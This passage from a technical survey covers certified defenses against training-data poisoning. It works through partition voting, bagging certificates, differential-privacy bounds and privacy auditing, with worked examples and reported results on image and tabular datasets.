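In April 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still named DPA, Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election as the state of the art against general poisoning. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses plain DPA with 100 shards as its voting baseline on CIFAR-10.

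*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* extends partitioning to graphs, where a single change can affect several shards. When the attacker can alter both labels and links, sparse data typically limit the defender to about ten shards. Hardly any predictions then have a certificate against even one changed label or link.

### One budget against the whole test set

All the figures so far are calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of insertions for each test image. A real attacker has to use one set for all of them, and insertions that flip one prediction may have no effect on another.

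Suppose three models classify three images as cat or dog. Models 1 and 2 are right about the first image, models 2 and 3 about the second, and models 1 and 3 about the third. Each image gets the correct label by two votes to one, so each has a radius of 0 and certified accuracy at r = 1 is 0%. But an insertion into shard 1 affects only model 1, so it can flip only the predictions for the first and third images. An insertion into shard 2 or shard 3 can also flip only two predictions, so at least one of the three stays correct after any single insertion.

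Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, turn this reasoning into an optimisation problem. The attacker picks at most r shards, and the same choice applies to every test input. The aim is to make as many predictions as possible open to change. Let a_i be 1 if the attacker poisons shard i and 0 if not, and let c be the original prediction for x. For DPA the problem is

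maximise, over a₁, …, a_S, the number of test inputs x for which

v_c(x) − L(x) < max over c′ ≠ c of [ v_c′(x) + G_c′(x) + ½·1(c′ < c) ],

subject to a_i ∈ {0, 1} and a₁ + … + a_S ≤ r.

L(x) is the number of poisoned models that voted for c before the attack, which is the most votes c can lose. G_c′(x) is the number of poisoned models that did not vote for c′ before the attack, which is the most votes c′ can gain. The half vote breaks ties in favour of the lower class number. If the maximum is M_A and there are M test inputs, at least M − M_A predictions stay the same under any attack of size r. Counting only correctly classified inputs gives a lower bound on accuracy instead.

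For a single test input, this is the ordinary certificate. For thousands, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Chen and colleagues split the test set into small groups, solve the problem for each group and add up the maxima. Because this allows a different attack on each group, the sum may exceed the true maximum. The resulting guarantee is weaker but still valid.

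On CIFAR-10 with 50 shards and r = 10, single-input certificates guaranteed 4,705 correct predictions out of 10,000, while the collective certificate guaranteed 5,113. The number of correct predictions that an attack could spoil fell by 17.8%, from about 2,300 to about 1,900. At r = 2 the reduction was 26.8%. The reduction shrinks as r grows because an attacker who can insert more points has more combinations to choose from, and some of them spoil predictions on many images at once.

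Splitting the test set into small groups gave better results here than solving for the whole set at once, which guaranteed only 4,848. Chen and colleagues limited the solver to two seconds per test image, which was enough to find good answers for small groups but only a loose bound for the full problem.

Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of guarantee directly for an attack of one change, where a computer can simply try every piece:

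| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy | Single-input guarantee | Collective guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, S = 1,200, DPA | 95.75% | 95.71% | 95.71% |
| CIFAR-10, S = 50, DPA | 70.15% | 67.85% | 68.79% |
| CIFAR-10, S = 50, Finite Aggregation, d = 32 | 70.44% | 68.92% | 69.34% |
| GTSRB, S = 100, DPA | 55.56% | 53.26% | 53.96% |

The differences are under one point, but they could not be much larger, because a single change puts few predictions at risk. For DPA on CIFAR-10, the collective guarantee recovers 0.94 points of the 2.30-point gap between clean accuracy and the single-input figure. It also roughly halves the advantage of Finite Aggregation, from 1.07 points to 0.55, so the gains from the two methods partly overlap.

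A collective certificate does not identify which predictions survive an attack. Like a bound on average accuracy, it is useful to a spam filter operator who cares about the total number of errors, but not to a person an attacker has singled out.

### Hash bagging

In DPA, the number of models fixes how much data each one gets. Chen and colleagues remove this constraint with hash bagging, which lets the defender choose a training-set size b for each model. The defender hashes the n training points into about n/b shards and, if that gives too few models, divides the same data again with new hash functions until there are enough. An inserted point reaches at most one shard in each division.

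Bagging usually draws each model's training set at random, so a single example can end up in many training sets. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, each trained on 2% of the data, random draws gave no certified predictions at r = 5, while hash bagging guaranteed 5,864 correct predictions, even with single-input certificates.

On a set of clothing photographs, however, the collective guarantee was highest with exactly one division, which is DPA, and declined slightly as more were added. Overlap helps in Finite Aggregation because the piece an example falls into determines all d models that it reaches, but with separate hash functions, an attacker can search for an example that lands in a vulnerable shard under each one.

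### Predicting numbers

*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) takes the median of the shard models' predictions when the models predict a quantity, such as a house price. Voting does not work directly in this case because the models may all give different answers. Averaging is unsafe because one poisoned model can move the average by any amount.

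Suppose five models predict temperatures of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 24 degrees, and the defender wants a guarantee that the prediction stays at or below 22. The median is 20. If an insertion turns the 18 into 1,000, the median moves to 21, which is still within the limit. A second insertion that does the same to the 19 moves it to 24. For an odd number of shards S and a limit ξ, the certified radius is

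R = (number of models that predict ξ or less) − (S + 1)/2,

which here is 4 − 3 = 1. The limit divides the models into two camps, so the question is again how many votes the majority can lose. For a range with an upper and a lower limit, the defender computes the radius for each and takes the smaller one.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also built a version with overlapping shards, and a weighted version for models that take more than one change to push past the limit. With both refinements, they certified that half of the test predictions on a set of house prices would stay within 15% of the true price if 1% of the training data were deleted. They tested the weighted version only against deletions because they had no general way to work out how many insertions a model can withstand, so the 1% figure does not apply to an attacker who adds examples.

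Their simplest method does cover insertions. It predicts the median price of the k most similar houses in the training set. Each inserted house can displace at most one of these neighbours, so the formula above holds with k in place of S. On the same data, the method certified 30% of predictions against changes to 4% of the training set, about 100 houses. It was less accurate than the shard models when the attack was small or absent.

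## Random subsamples and the bagging certificate

In the voting methods above, a hash decides which models an inserted example can affect. Jia and colleagues instead train each model on a random subsample of b training examples and have the models vote. They draw each example in a subsample separately from the whole training set, so the same example can appear more than once. Leo Breiman introduced this method, called bagging, in 1996 to reduce overfitting.

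If the subsample size b is small, most models are trained without any poisoned examples. Suppose an attacker adds 100 images to the 60,000 in MNIST, and b is 30. Each draw picks an original image with probability 60,000/60,100, so all 30 draws do so with probability (60,000/60,100)^30, or about 95%. Even with 1,000 added images, 61% of subsamples contain no added images.

People who use bagging only for accuracy draw much larger subsamples. Levine and Feizi cite a recommendation to give each model half of the training set and point out that one poisoned example would then affect half of the models.

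### From clean subsamples to a certificate

Let p_c be the probability that a model trained on a random subsample gives the test input x the label c. This is the share of votes that c would get if the defender could train a model on every possible subsample. The bagging classifier predicts the label with the largest share. Let g be the gap between the two largest shares.

After r insertions the training set has n + r examples, and a random subsample is clean with probability

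q = (n / (n + r))^b.

The clean subsamples are the same ones as before the attack, all equally likely, so the vote shares among them have not changed. In the worst case, every other subsample votes for the runner-up s. Class c then has a share of q·p_c and s has q·p_s + (1 − q), so c still wins if q·g > 1 − q. Solving this for r gives

r < n · ((1 + g)^(1/b) − 1).

With n = 60,000, b = 30 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the gap is 0.8 and the formula allows 1,187 insertions. With that many insertions, 44% of the subsamples contain an inserted image. If all of those subsamples vote for the runner-up, the leading class's share falls to 0.50004 and the runner-up's rises to 0.49996.

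Modifying r existing examples affects a share 1 − (1 − r/n)^b of the original subsamples. In the worst case, all of these had voted for c and now vote for s, so the lead of c shrinks by twice that share. Deleting r examples removes the same subsamples without replacing them with hostile ones, so the lead shrinks by only that share.

| Attack | Condition on r | Largest r for n = 60,000, b = 30, g = 0.8 |
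|---|---|---|
| Insertions only | r < n · ((1 + g)^(1/b) − 1) | 1,187 |
| Modifications only | r < n · (1 − (1 − g/2)^(1/b)) | 1,013 |
| Deletions only | r < n · (1 − (1 − g)^(1/b)) | 3,134 |

For an attacker who can mix all three, Jia and colleagues' theorem requires

(n′/n)^b − 2 · ((max(n, n′) − r)/n)^b + 1 < g

for every size n′ that the poisoned training set could have, from n − r to n + r. (The theorem also contains rounding terms that are too small to matter.) Here r counts a modification as one change. Setting n′ to n + r, n or n − r gives the three rows of the table. The worst case for the defender turns out to be n′ = n, so the general budget is the same as the budget for modifications. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the two curves coincide.

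The insertion budget is larger because an insertion leaves all the original data in place. An attacker who modifies examples can pick ones that supported the winning class, so each change removes support for that class as well as adding support for another. The difference is greatest in close votes. In the example, a gap of 0.2 allows 365 insertions but only 210 modifications, while a unanimous vote allows 1,402 insertions and 1,370 modifications.

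The deletion budget is useful to a defender who fears that an attack has already happened, because undoing r insertions means deleting r examples. If the vote on the current data has a gap of 0.8, deleting any 3,134 examples would not change the prediction, so the defender doesn't need to know which ones the attacker added.

Jia and colleagues prove their theorem with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same condition with sums over clean and poisoned subsamples, much as above. Its proof also covers drawing without replacement and including each example independently with probability b/n. The three ways of drawing gave nearly the same certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

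When subsamples are small, many of them lack whole classes. With b = 30 and ten equally common classes, over a third are missing at least one. Chen and colleagues found that models trained on unbalanced subsamples tend to predict whichever class is most frequent in them, which splits the vote, so they rebalance the classes within each subsample during training. This doesn't affect the proof, because each model still depends only on its own subsample.

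### Estimating the vote shares

No defender can train a model on each of the 60,000^30 possible subsamples, so Jia and colleagues train N models, usually 1,000, and count their votes. From the counts they calculate a lower bound on the winner's share and an upper bound on the runner-up's, using the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives exact confidence limits for a proportion. The difference between these bounds replaces g in the formulas.

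An unlucky set of draws can make the bounds wrong. Jia and colleagues keep the probability of any wrong certificate in the test set below α = 0.001. They divide α by 10,000, because the same 1,000 models classify all 10,000 test images, and then by the ten classes. This leaves an error probability of 10⁻⁸ for each bound.

Suppose all 1,000 models vote for the same class. If the true share were p, this would happen with probability p^1000, which equals 10⁻⁸ when p is about 0.982. So a unanimous vote guarantees only a share of at least 0.982 and a gap of at least 0.964. In the MNIST example, this lowers the insertion budget from 1,402 to 1,364. The budget falls further when the vote is closer. If the models split 900 to 100, the bounds on the two shares are about 0.84 and 0.16, so the guaranteed gap is about 0.68 instead of 0.8, and the budget falls from 1,187 to about 1,040.

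The number of models matters much more than α. With 1,000 models, making α ten times smaller lowers the proven share for a unanimous vote only from 0.982 to 0.979. The proven share falls to 0.83 with 100 models and 0.69 with 50. Levine and Feizi consider the need for many models a serious drawback for poisoning defenses in particular, because each additional vote requires training another model.

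The certificate also applies to the ideal vote over all possible subsamples, whereas a deployed system has only N models. After 1,187 insertions in the example, the top two classes' ideal vote shares could be almost equal, and a vote of 1,000 models could then pick either class. Jia and colleagues' procedure abstains when it cannot separate the top two classes, so an attack just within the certified budget can make the system abstain even though the ideal prediction has not changed.

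### What the tightness theorem shows

Jia and colleagues also prove that their budget is tight, assuming that the known bounds on the vote shares are consistent with each other and that the rounding terms are zero. For any r above the budget, there is a learning algorithm that satisfies these bounds, and a poisoned training set with r changes, for which the original class loses or ties. Proving a larger budget from the same bounds therefore requires knowing something about the learning algorithm.

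The proof uses an artificial learning algorithm that votes for the runner-up whenever its subsample contains an example that was not in the original data. A real neural network trained on 30 digits would rarely change its answer because one of them is new, so the theorem does not imply that 1,188 insertions would succeed against such a network. The theorem also does not rule out larger budgets for a defender who analyses the models themselves, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues did for label flips. Training more models can also raise the budget by tightening the bounds.

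The artificial algorithm reacts to any new example, true or false, so limiting the attacker to truthful insertions would not increase the budget either, unless the proof also used some property of the learner.

### The results from 2020

Jia and colleagues certified an accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST against 100 poisoned examples, using 1,000 models trained on 100 images each. This figure covers any mix of changes to 100 examples, which requires a vote gap of 0.31. A gap of 0.18 is enough for insertions alone, so the certified accuracy against them is at least 91.1%.

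They also tested the method on the easier task of telling handwritten ones from sevens, with 13,007 training images and b = 50. At 50 poisoned examples, its certified accuracy was 96.95%, while that of a differentially private classifier they trained for comparison was zero.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used b = 500, because a network learns little about photographs from 30 examples. On both datasets, a larger b raised clean accuracy but made certified accuracy fall faster as the attack grew. A larger b also reduces the size of the largest attack that can be certified. With b = 500 and 1,000 models, even a unanimous vote certifies robustness to at most 65 changes of any kind, or 67 insertions.

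A pretrained feature extractor eases this trade-off. Jia and colleagues trained each base model on features from Inception-v3, a network pretrained on the photograph collection ImageNet. They could then reduce b from 500 to 100, which raises the ceiling to 327 changes, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved substantially. They assumed that nobody had poisoned Inception-v3, so the certificate does not cover an attacker who can tamper with its training data.

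Chen and colleagues raised certified accuracy at every attack size by giving every model a small set of examples known to be clean in addition to its random subsample.

### Random and hashed subsets compared

DPA gives each model as much data as bagging when the number of shards S is n/b. The insertion budgets are then approximately

bagging: (n/b) · ln(1 + g)

DPA: (n/b) · g/2.

In the MNIST example, bagging tolerates 1,187 insertions and DPA tolerates 800. For the same vote gap, bagging tolerates nearly twice as many insertions as DPA when the vote is close and 39% more when it is unanimous.

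Under DPA, an attacker can use the hash to send each inserted example to a shard whose model votes for the winner. Bagging draws subsamples at random, so the attacker can't choose where an inserted example lands, and many of the subsamples that include it have models that would have voted for the runner-up anyway.

When the attacker changes existing examples, they can aim under both methods, and random draws have little advantage. Levine and Feizi calculated the difference for 200 flipped labels in a training set of 60,000, with 50 labels per model. The flipped labels reach 15.4% of random subsets and at most 16.7% of hashed ones. The winner's lead must be at least twice these shares, which is 0.31 for random subsets and 0.33 for hashed ones.

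Exact copies of one image can change only one vote under DPA, but they are a greater threat to bagging. A random draw can pick any of the copies, so a thousand copies appear in as many subsamples as a thousand different images would.

Hashing did far better in a direct test. In their later work on hash bagging, Chen and colleagues trained the same number of models on the same amount of data with each method. The table shows certified accuracy for separate test inputs on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs with 60,000 training images.

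| Dataset and number of models | r | Random subsamples, Jia and colleagues' certificate | Hashed subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 50 | 5 | 65.57% | 86.35% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 50 | 10 | 52.01% | 82.46% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 100 | 20 | 61.03% | 77.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 5 | 15.01% | 58.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 10 | 4.88% | 47.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 20 | 5.67% | 30.08% |

Most of the difference probably comes from the small number of models. Even a unanimous vote of fifty models guarantees a gap of only 0.38, which certifies at most ten changes of any kind with 50,000 training images and b = 1,000. The formula for insertions alone would have certified up to 16 insertions, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to bagging if the attacker can only insert.

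Chen and colleagues found a certificate of zero at r = 5 for random draws on CIFAR-10. This certificate is for the 50 trained models themselves, not for the ideal vote. Random draws spread the examples unevenly, so about 23 of the 50,000 images should land in six or more of the 50 subsamples. An attacker who changes five of these images can reach more than half of the models. This problem does not arise in the ideal vote because every example has the same influence.

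Levine and Feizi note that bagging's median certificates were smaller than their own on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the formulas for insertions suggest they should be larger. DPA's median radius of 9 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a gap of about 36%, at which bagging would certify 15 insertions. But Jia and colleagues' main curves are for an attacker who can also modify examples. Against that attacker, bagging certifies only nine changes at the same gap, and estimation error lowers the figure further. The two groups also used different networks, so comparing their medians doesn't show which way of dividing the data is better.

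The two methods also train on different numbers of examples, n in total for DPA's models and N·b for bagging's. With Jia and colleagues' usual settings, N·b is 30,000 on MNIST, half the size of the training set, and 500,000 on CIFAR-10, ten times its size. Unlike DPA, bagging doesn't require the defender to make training reproducible, because its proof allows the learning algorithm to be random.

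## Differential privacy as a bound on the effect of r inserted points

Differential privacy uses random noise to limit the effect of an inserted example, which every model may train on. Bagging instead keeps the example away from most of the models.

Suppose the factory wants a single label for all the parts from one machine, and its records show 12 sound parts and 5 faulty ones. A majority rule would always choose "sound". A private rule instead picks a label at random, with probability proportional to a weight of e^(0.3 × the label's number of records). "Sound" gets a weight of 36.6 and "faulty" a weight of 4.5, so the rule picks "faulty" with probability 10.9%. One more faulty record multiplies the weight of "faulty" by e^0.3, or 1.35, and raises its probability to 14.2%.

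Adding or removing one record changes either probability by at most a factor of e^0.3, whatever the records contain. The rule is therefore differentially private with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0. The same bound that hides any one part's record also limits the effect of a record that an attacker plants, whether that record is true or false.

Neural networks need a different method, usually DP-SGD. At each step it draws a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, the direction in which that example would move the model. It shortens every gradient that exceeds a fixed length and adds Gaussian noise before updating the model. The length limit caps how far an inserted example can move the model in one step, and the noise masks most of that effect.

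### From one record to r

To bound the effect of r insertions, add them one at a time. Let D₀ be the clean training set, D₁ the set after one insertion, and so on up to D_r. Each set differs from the one before by a single record, so with δ = 0 the definition of differential privacy applies r times:

Pr[M(D_r) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D_(r−1)) ∈ E] ≤ … ≤ e^(rε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ E].

This is called group privacy. The bound also applies to decreases, so no probability can fall below e^(−rε) times its original value. If the definition counts only additions and removals as single changes, a replacement counts as two changes, and the factor for r replacements is e^(2rε).

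When δ is above zero, every step adds another δ, and the later steps multiply the ones already added:

Pr[M(D_r) ∈ E] ≤ e^(rε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ E] + δ · (e^(rε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

With ε = 0.3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the last term is 0.0001 after five insertions. After 35 insertions it exceeds 1, so the bound no longer restricts the result.

The exponential growth can occur. In the factory example, each planted record multiplies the odds of "faulty" by exactly e^0.3, so seven planted records make the two labels equally likely, and an eighth makes "faulty" more likely.

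### Bounds on the average outcome

Ma and colleagues used this chain to limit what an attacker can achieve on average. They describe the attacker's aim as a cost C that the attacker wants to make small, such as the accuracy of the model or its distance from a model the attacker would prefer. J(D) is the expected cost after training on D, averaged over the random noise in training. If the cost is never negative and δ = 0, then for every poisoned set D′ with r changes

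J(D′) ≥ e^(−rε) · J(D).

The proof expresses the expected cost as a sum, over all thresholds a, of the probability that the cost exceeds a. Differential privacy limits how far each of these probabilities can fall, so it also limits how far the sum can fall.

The theorem also implies that an attacker needs at least (ln τ)/ε changes to divide the expected cost by τ. With ε = 0.1, the attacker needs at least 7 changes to halve the cost and at least 24 to cut it to a tenth.

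For an attacker who wants to raise the error rate, the cost is the error rate with a minus sign, and the theorem limits the expected error to e^(rε) times its clean value. A further version covers δ above zero, provided the cost has an upper limit C̄:

J(D′) ≥ e^(−rε) · (J(D) + C̄δ/(e^ε − 1)) − C̄δ/(e^ε − 1).

No attacker can reduce the expected cost to zero when δ = 0, but the theorem allows it after a finite number of changes when δ is positive.

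These bounds apply to averages over training runs. For example, expected accuracy is 60% if the model is 90% accurate in two out of three runs and wrong on every input in the third. The bounds also do not show which test inputs the model still classifies correctly.

*Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (Vos et al., 2023) applies the theorem to decision trees, which classify an input by applying a short series of tests to it. Its method, PrivaTree, adds randomness to the choice of tests and to the label at the end of each branch. The paper evaluated PrivaTree on 16 balanced two-class datasets of numerical records. On a set of bank marketing records with ε = 0.1, the trees were 65.0% accurate, and the theorem guaranteed at least 29.2% accuracy after an attacker poisoned 0.1% of the training data. With ε = 0.01, accuracy was 52.2% and the guaranteed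 minimum was 48.2%.

Flipping a coin would give 50% accuracy on such data, and no attacker could reduce that. At 0.1% poisoning, the trees' guaranteed accuracy exceeded 50% on only three of the 16 datasets, and the highest was 52.9%. The guarantees were weakest on large datasets because the bound depends on the number of poisoned records, not their share. On a forest-cover dataset, 0.1% is about 450 records, and the guarantee with ε = 0.01 fell from 72.7% to 0.8%. Vos and colleagues also ran DPA with 1,000 trees, which gave much stronger guarantees but did not provide privacy or a single tree that a person could read.

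The private trees resisted an actual attack far better than the proven limit guarantees. Vos and colleagues added images of handwritten zeros with a small pattern in the corner and the false label "one", so that the tree would classify any zero with this pattern as a one. The attack succeeded almost every time against an ordinary tree when they poisoned 0.01% of the 11,200 training images, or about one image. Against the private trees, it succeeded less than 20% of the time on average, even with 112 poisoned images. For that many images, the proven limit on the attack's success rate is at least 67% for ε = 0.01 and almost 100% for ε = 0.1. Accuracy on clean data was 99.6% for the ordinary tree, 95.1% for ε = 0.1 and 77.7% for ε = 0.01.

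### A certificate for one prediction

To certify a single prediction, the defender trains many models on the same data, with fresh noise each time, and takes a vote over their predicted labels. The prediction being certified is the label that a privately trained model is most likely to give.

Suppose there are two classes, and the models give the winning label with probability 0.9. The rival's probability starts at 0.1 and can grow to at most 0.1 · e^(rε) after r insertions. The prediction holds as long as this stays below one half, so

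r < (ln 5)/ε ≈ 1.61/ε.

With ε = 0.3, the bound certifies 5 insertions, since 0.1 · e^1.5 is 0.448 and 0.1 · e^1.8 is 0.605. With ε = 1, it certifies only one. The same argument works for any number of classes if 0.1 is the combined probability of all the other labels. For δ = 0, the table shows how the certified radius depends on ε and on how often the models agree.

| ε | Winner at 0.9 | Winner at 0.99 | Winner at 0.999 |
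|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 39 | 62 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 13 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Making dissenting votes ten times rarer increases the certified radius by only about 2.3/ε insertions. Halving ε doubles the radius if the vote stays the same, but a smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the models less accurate and the vote closer.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, proved a rule that needs only the probabilities of the top two classes, p_c and p_s. The prediction holds for every r below

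(1/(2ε)) · ln[ (p_c(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (p_s(e^ε − 1) + δ) ].

The factor of 2 arises because the rule allows the winner's probability to shrink by a factor of e^(rε) while the rival's grows by the same factor. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with ε = 0.3, the rule certifies 3 insertions, compared with 5 from the argument about one half. It does not use the fact that the winner can lose only as much probability as the other classes gain. The rule does better when many classes share the remaining probability. If the winner has 0.4 and no rival has more than 0.05, it still certifies 3 insertions, while the argument about one half certifies none because the other classes already total 0.6. A defender can calculate both and use the larger.

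### Why bagging certified so much more

On handwritten ones and sevens, with 50 poisoned examples, bagging scored 96.95% and the differentially private classifier scored 0%. Jia and colleagues trained the private classifier by DP-SGD with ε = 0.3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, values they chose to make the two methods about equally accurate without an attack. The two scores are different kinds of guarantee, because the private classifier's is Ma and colleagues' bound on expected accuracy, while bagging's covers each test image separately.

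At r = 50 the factor e^(−rε) is about three in ten million, and with the δ term the guaranteed accuracy falls to zero even for a perfect classifier. Bounding the error rate instead of the accuracy can give a stronger guarantee when r is small. Suppose the private classifier is 97% accurate on clean data. At r = 5 the bound on accuracy guarantees only 22%, but the bound on the error rate limits errors to 13%, which guarantees 87% accuracy. By r = 12, however, the bound on the error rate no longer guarantees anything.

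Describing the training noise by a single pair of ε and δ also weakens the certificate. One training procedure satisfies the definition for many pairs, and *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses all of them at once. In its experiments, the noise in DP-SGD behaved much like a single draw of Gaussian noise. If the same held for Jia and colleagues' classifier, a winning label with probability 0.9 would be safe against about 14 insertions instead of 5. A unanimous vote of 1,000 models, with their allowance for sampling error, would certify about 24 instead of 11.

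Crude accounting therefore explains much of the gap at ten or twenty insertions, but almost none of it at 50. Certifying 50 insertions at this noise level would require models that disagree only about four times in a million, and 1,000 models are too few to establish a rate that low.

The remaining gap comes from how the two methods limit influence. With 50 examples per model, 50 insertions reach only about 17% of bagging's subsamples. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* describes DPA in terms of differential privacy. Picking one of the S shard models at random satisfies the definition for r changes with ε = 0 and δ = r/S. The attack's effect then grows in proportion to r instead of exponentially, and putting these values into the vote gives DPA's budget of about half the lead. This guarantee is nearly worthless for privacy, because a model trained without noise may reveal a record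 in its shard. It is more useful against poisoning, where a small chance of complete influence does less harm than a modest influence that compounds with every insertion.

### Malicious users in federated learning

Xie and colleagues developed their rule for federated learning, in which many users train a shared model on their own devices and send only the changes to a central server. In this setting, differential privacy can protect each user's entire data, with two datasets counted as neighbours if they differ by all the data of one user. The server shortens any update that exceeds a fixed length and adds noise. If the server is honest, the certificate covers a limited number of malicious users, each of whom can hold any number of false examples or send an update that did not come from any data.

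On handwritten zeros and ones with 200 users, Xie and colleagues certified some predictions against about four malicious users, with ε = 0.63 and a clean accuracy of 97%. They found that an intermediate ε worked best, because a large one directly weakens the guarantee and a small one requires so much noise that the models predict the label with low confidence. For classifying photographs as aeroplanes or birds, an ε of about 0.15 certified predictions against the largest number of malicious users.

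With so few users, δ also matters. Xie and colleagues set it to 0.0029, following the usual practice of making δ smaller than one over the number of protected units. At ε = 0.63, their formula gives a limit of about 4.5 users even if every model is completely certain of the label.

They also tested privacy for individual examples, with 10 users who add the noise during their own training. At an ε of about 0.4, this certified robustness to at most about 12 poisoned images of zeros and ones. The guarantee assumes that malicious users run the training program correctly and tamper only with their data.

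Certifying the predictions took 1,000 complete training runs on the same private data, so the privacy losses accumulate. By simple addition, 1,000 models with ε = 0.63 each have a combined ε of about 630. The robustness certificate still holds because it depends on the ε of a single run, but a defender who publishes the vote no longer offers users meaningful privacy. Using fewer runs lowers the combined ε but also lowers the confidence in the certificate. On the aeroplanes and birds, Xie and colleagues could certify robustness to at most four malicious users with 80% confidence at a combined ε of 10.15.

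### Attacks on private learners

Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners, by changing existing training examples rather than adding new ones. They targeted two simple methods, logistic regression for classification and ridge regression for predicting numbers. The learner added noise either to the finished model or to the objective it minimised. The attacker chose which examples to change, then adjusted them step by step to lower its own loss, averaged over possible draws of the noise.

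On an artificial dataset of 317 points with ε = 0.1, changing 10 points had little effect. When the attacker tried to move the model towards a preferred one, the attacker's loss (lower means a more successful attack) was 3.43 after 10 changes, compared with 1.20 when the attacker could change every point. The attacks became steadily stronger as the number of changes rose from 20 to 100.

Ma and colleagues then used the records of 310 orthopaedic patients, also with ε = 0.1. The attacker picked a cluster of ten patients with abnormal spines and tried to make the learner classify them as normal. The attack succeeded with budgets of up to 100 records, about a third of the data, in the sense that the average loss fell below that of an undecided model. In a data set of 1,598 red wines, with ε = 1, changing 100 wines (6.3%) considerably raised the predicted quality of one of the worst wines.

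None of these attacks came close to the theoretical limit. Under the theorem, 100 changes can divide the cost by at most about 22,000 when ε = 0.1. Ma and colleagues suggest that the attacks may be too weak, or that the theorem may be too pessimistic because it assumes nothing about the learner except its privacy. The attack with 100 changes got closer to the limit when they raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5.

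### Using poisoning to audit privacy

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, turned the argument around and used poisoning to measure how private DP-SGD really is. They trained many models on a clean dataset and many on a copy with r poisoned records, and counted how often some chosen outcome occurred in each group. Group privacy limits the ratio of the two probabilities to e^(rε), ignoring δ, so

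ε ≥ (1/r) · ln(p₁/p₀),

where p₁ is the larger probability and p₀ the smaller. If the outcome occurs in 60% of poisoned runs and 20% of clean runs, and r is 2, then ε must be at least 0.55. An implementation that promises less has a bug or a faulty proof. The actual audit replaces the two percentages with cautious confidence limits.

Ordinary poisoning attacks were poorly suited to this measurement because they rely on examples with very large gradients, which DP-SGD shortens. When Jagielski and colleagues trained on a set of clothing photographs with shortened gradients but no added noise, a standard attack could demonstrate an ε of at most 0.11, although training without noise has no finite ε. They therefore designed poisoned examples that push in the direction in which the clean data vary least, where even a small push is easier to detect. This raised the measured values about tenfold,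 to within roughly a factor of ten of the proven ε.

Later audits narrowed the gap between measured and proven ε by giving the attacker more power. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reports that an earlier audit on CIFAR-10 measured an ε below 1 when the proven value was 8, and that a better statistical test raises the measurement to almost 8. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) assumes an auditor who sees only the finished model's outputs but can choose the initial parameters. At a proven ε of 10, it reports measured values of 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10.

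The proven value for a single record is therefore close to the true worst case, and better proofs are unlikely to reduce it much. But the strongest audits do things that someone who only contributes data cannot, such as inserting arbitrary gradients or choosing the starting parameters. An ordinary planted example, especially a truthful one, probably has much less influence than ε allows.

A defender still can't put the measured ε into a certificate, because a stronger attack might exceed it. With 500 runs on each dataset and 99% confidence, Jagielski and colleagues also could not have demonstrated an ε above 4.54/r, however successful the attack. A tight audit for one record also doesn't establish how r records act together. The factor e^(rε) is based on each new example being able to do as much damage as the first, which is far too pessimistic with Gaussian noise.

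## Tighter certificates for noisy gradient training

Group privacy describes a whole training run with two numbers, ε and δ. DP-SGD gives an inserted example only a few chances to influence the model, so a proof based on the individual training steps can certify more insertions for the same models than group privacy can.

### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD repeats the following step hundreds or thousands of times:

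1. Put each training example into the batch independently with probability γ, the sampling rate.
2. Compute the gradient of every example in the batch, and shorten any that exceed a fixed length to that length (this is called clipping).
3. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise, and move the model a small distance against the total. In every direction, the noise has a standard deviation of σ times the clipping length. The number σ is the noise multiplier.

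Eight passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, with an average batch of 128 and σ = 3, take 3,125 steps. An inserted image enters each batch with probability 0.00256, so it takes part in about eight steps. It can move the sum by at most one clipping length per step, or about eight lengths in total if every move is in the same direction. The noise over the whole run has a standard deviation of 3 × √3,125, or about 168 lengths, so an attacker needs about 21 inserted images to shift the total by one standard deviation of the noise.

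Clipping limits an example's influence only if the other gradients in the batch don't depend on that example. Batch normalisation, which many image networks use, breaks this condition because it rescales each image's values using averages over the batch. In its experiments, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet and freezes these averages at their pretrained values.

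### Why one pair of ε and δ is not enough

A single training procedure satisfies differential privacy for many pairs of ε and δ. Its privacy profile is the function δ(ε) that gives the smallest valid δ for each ε.

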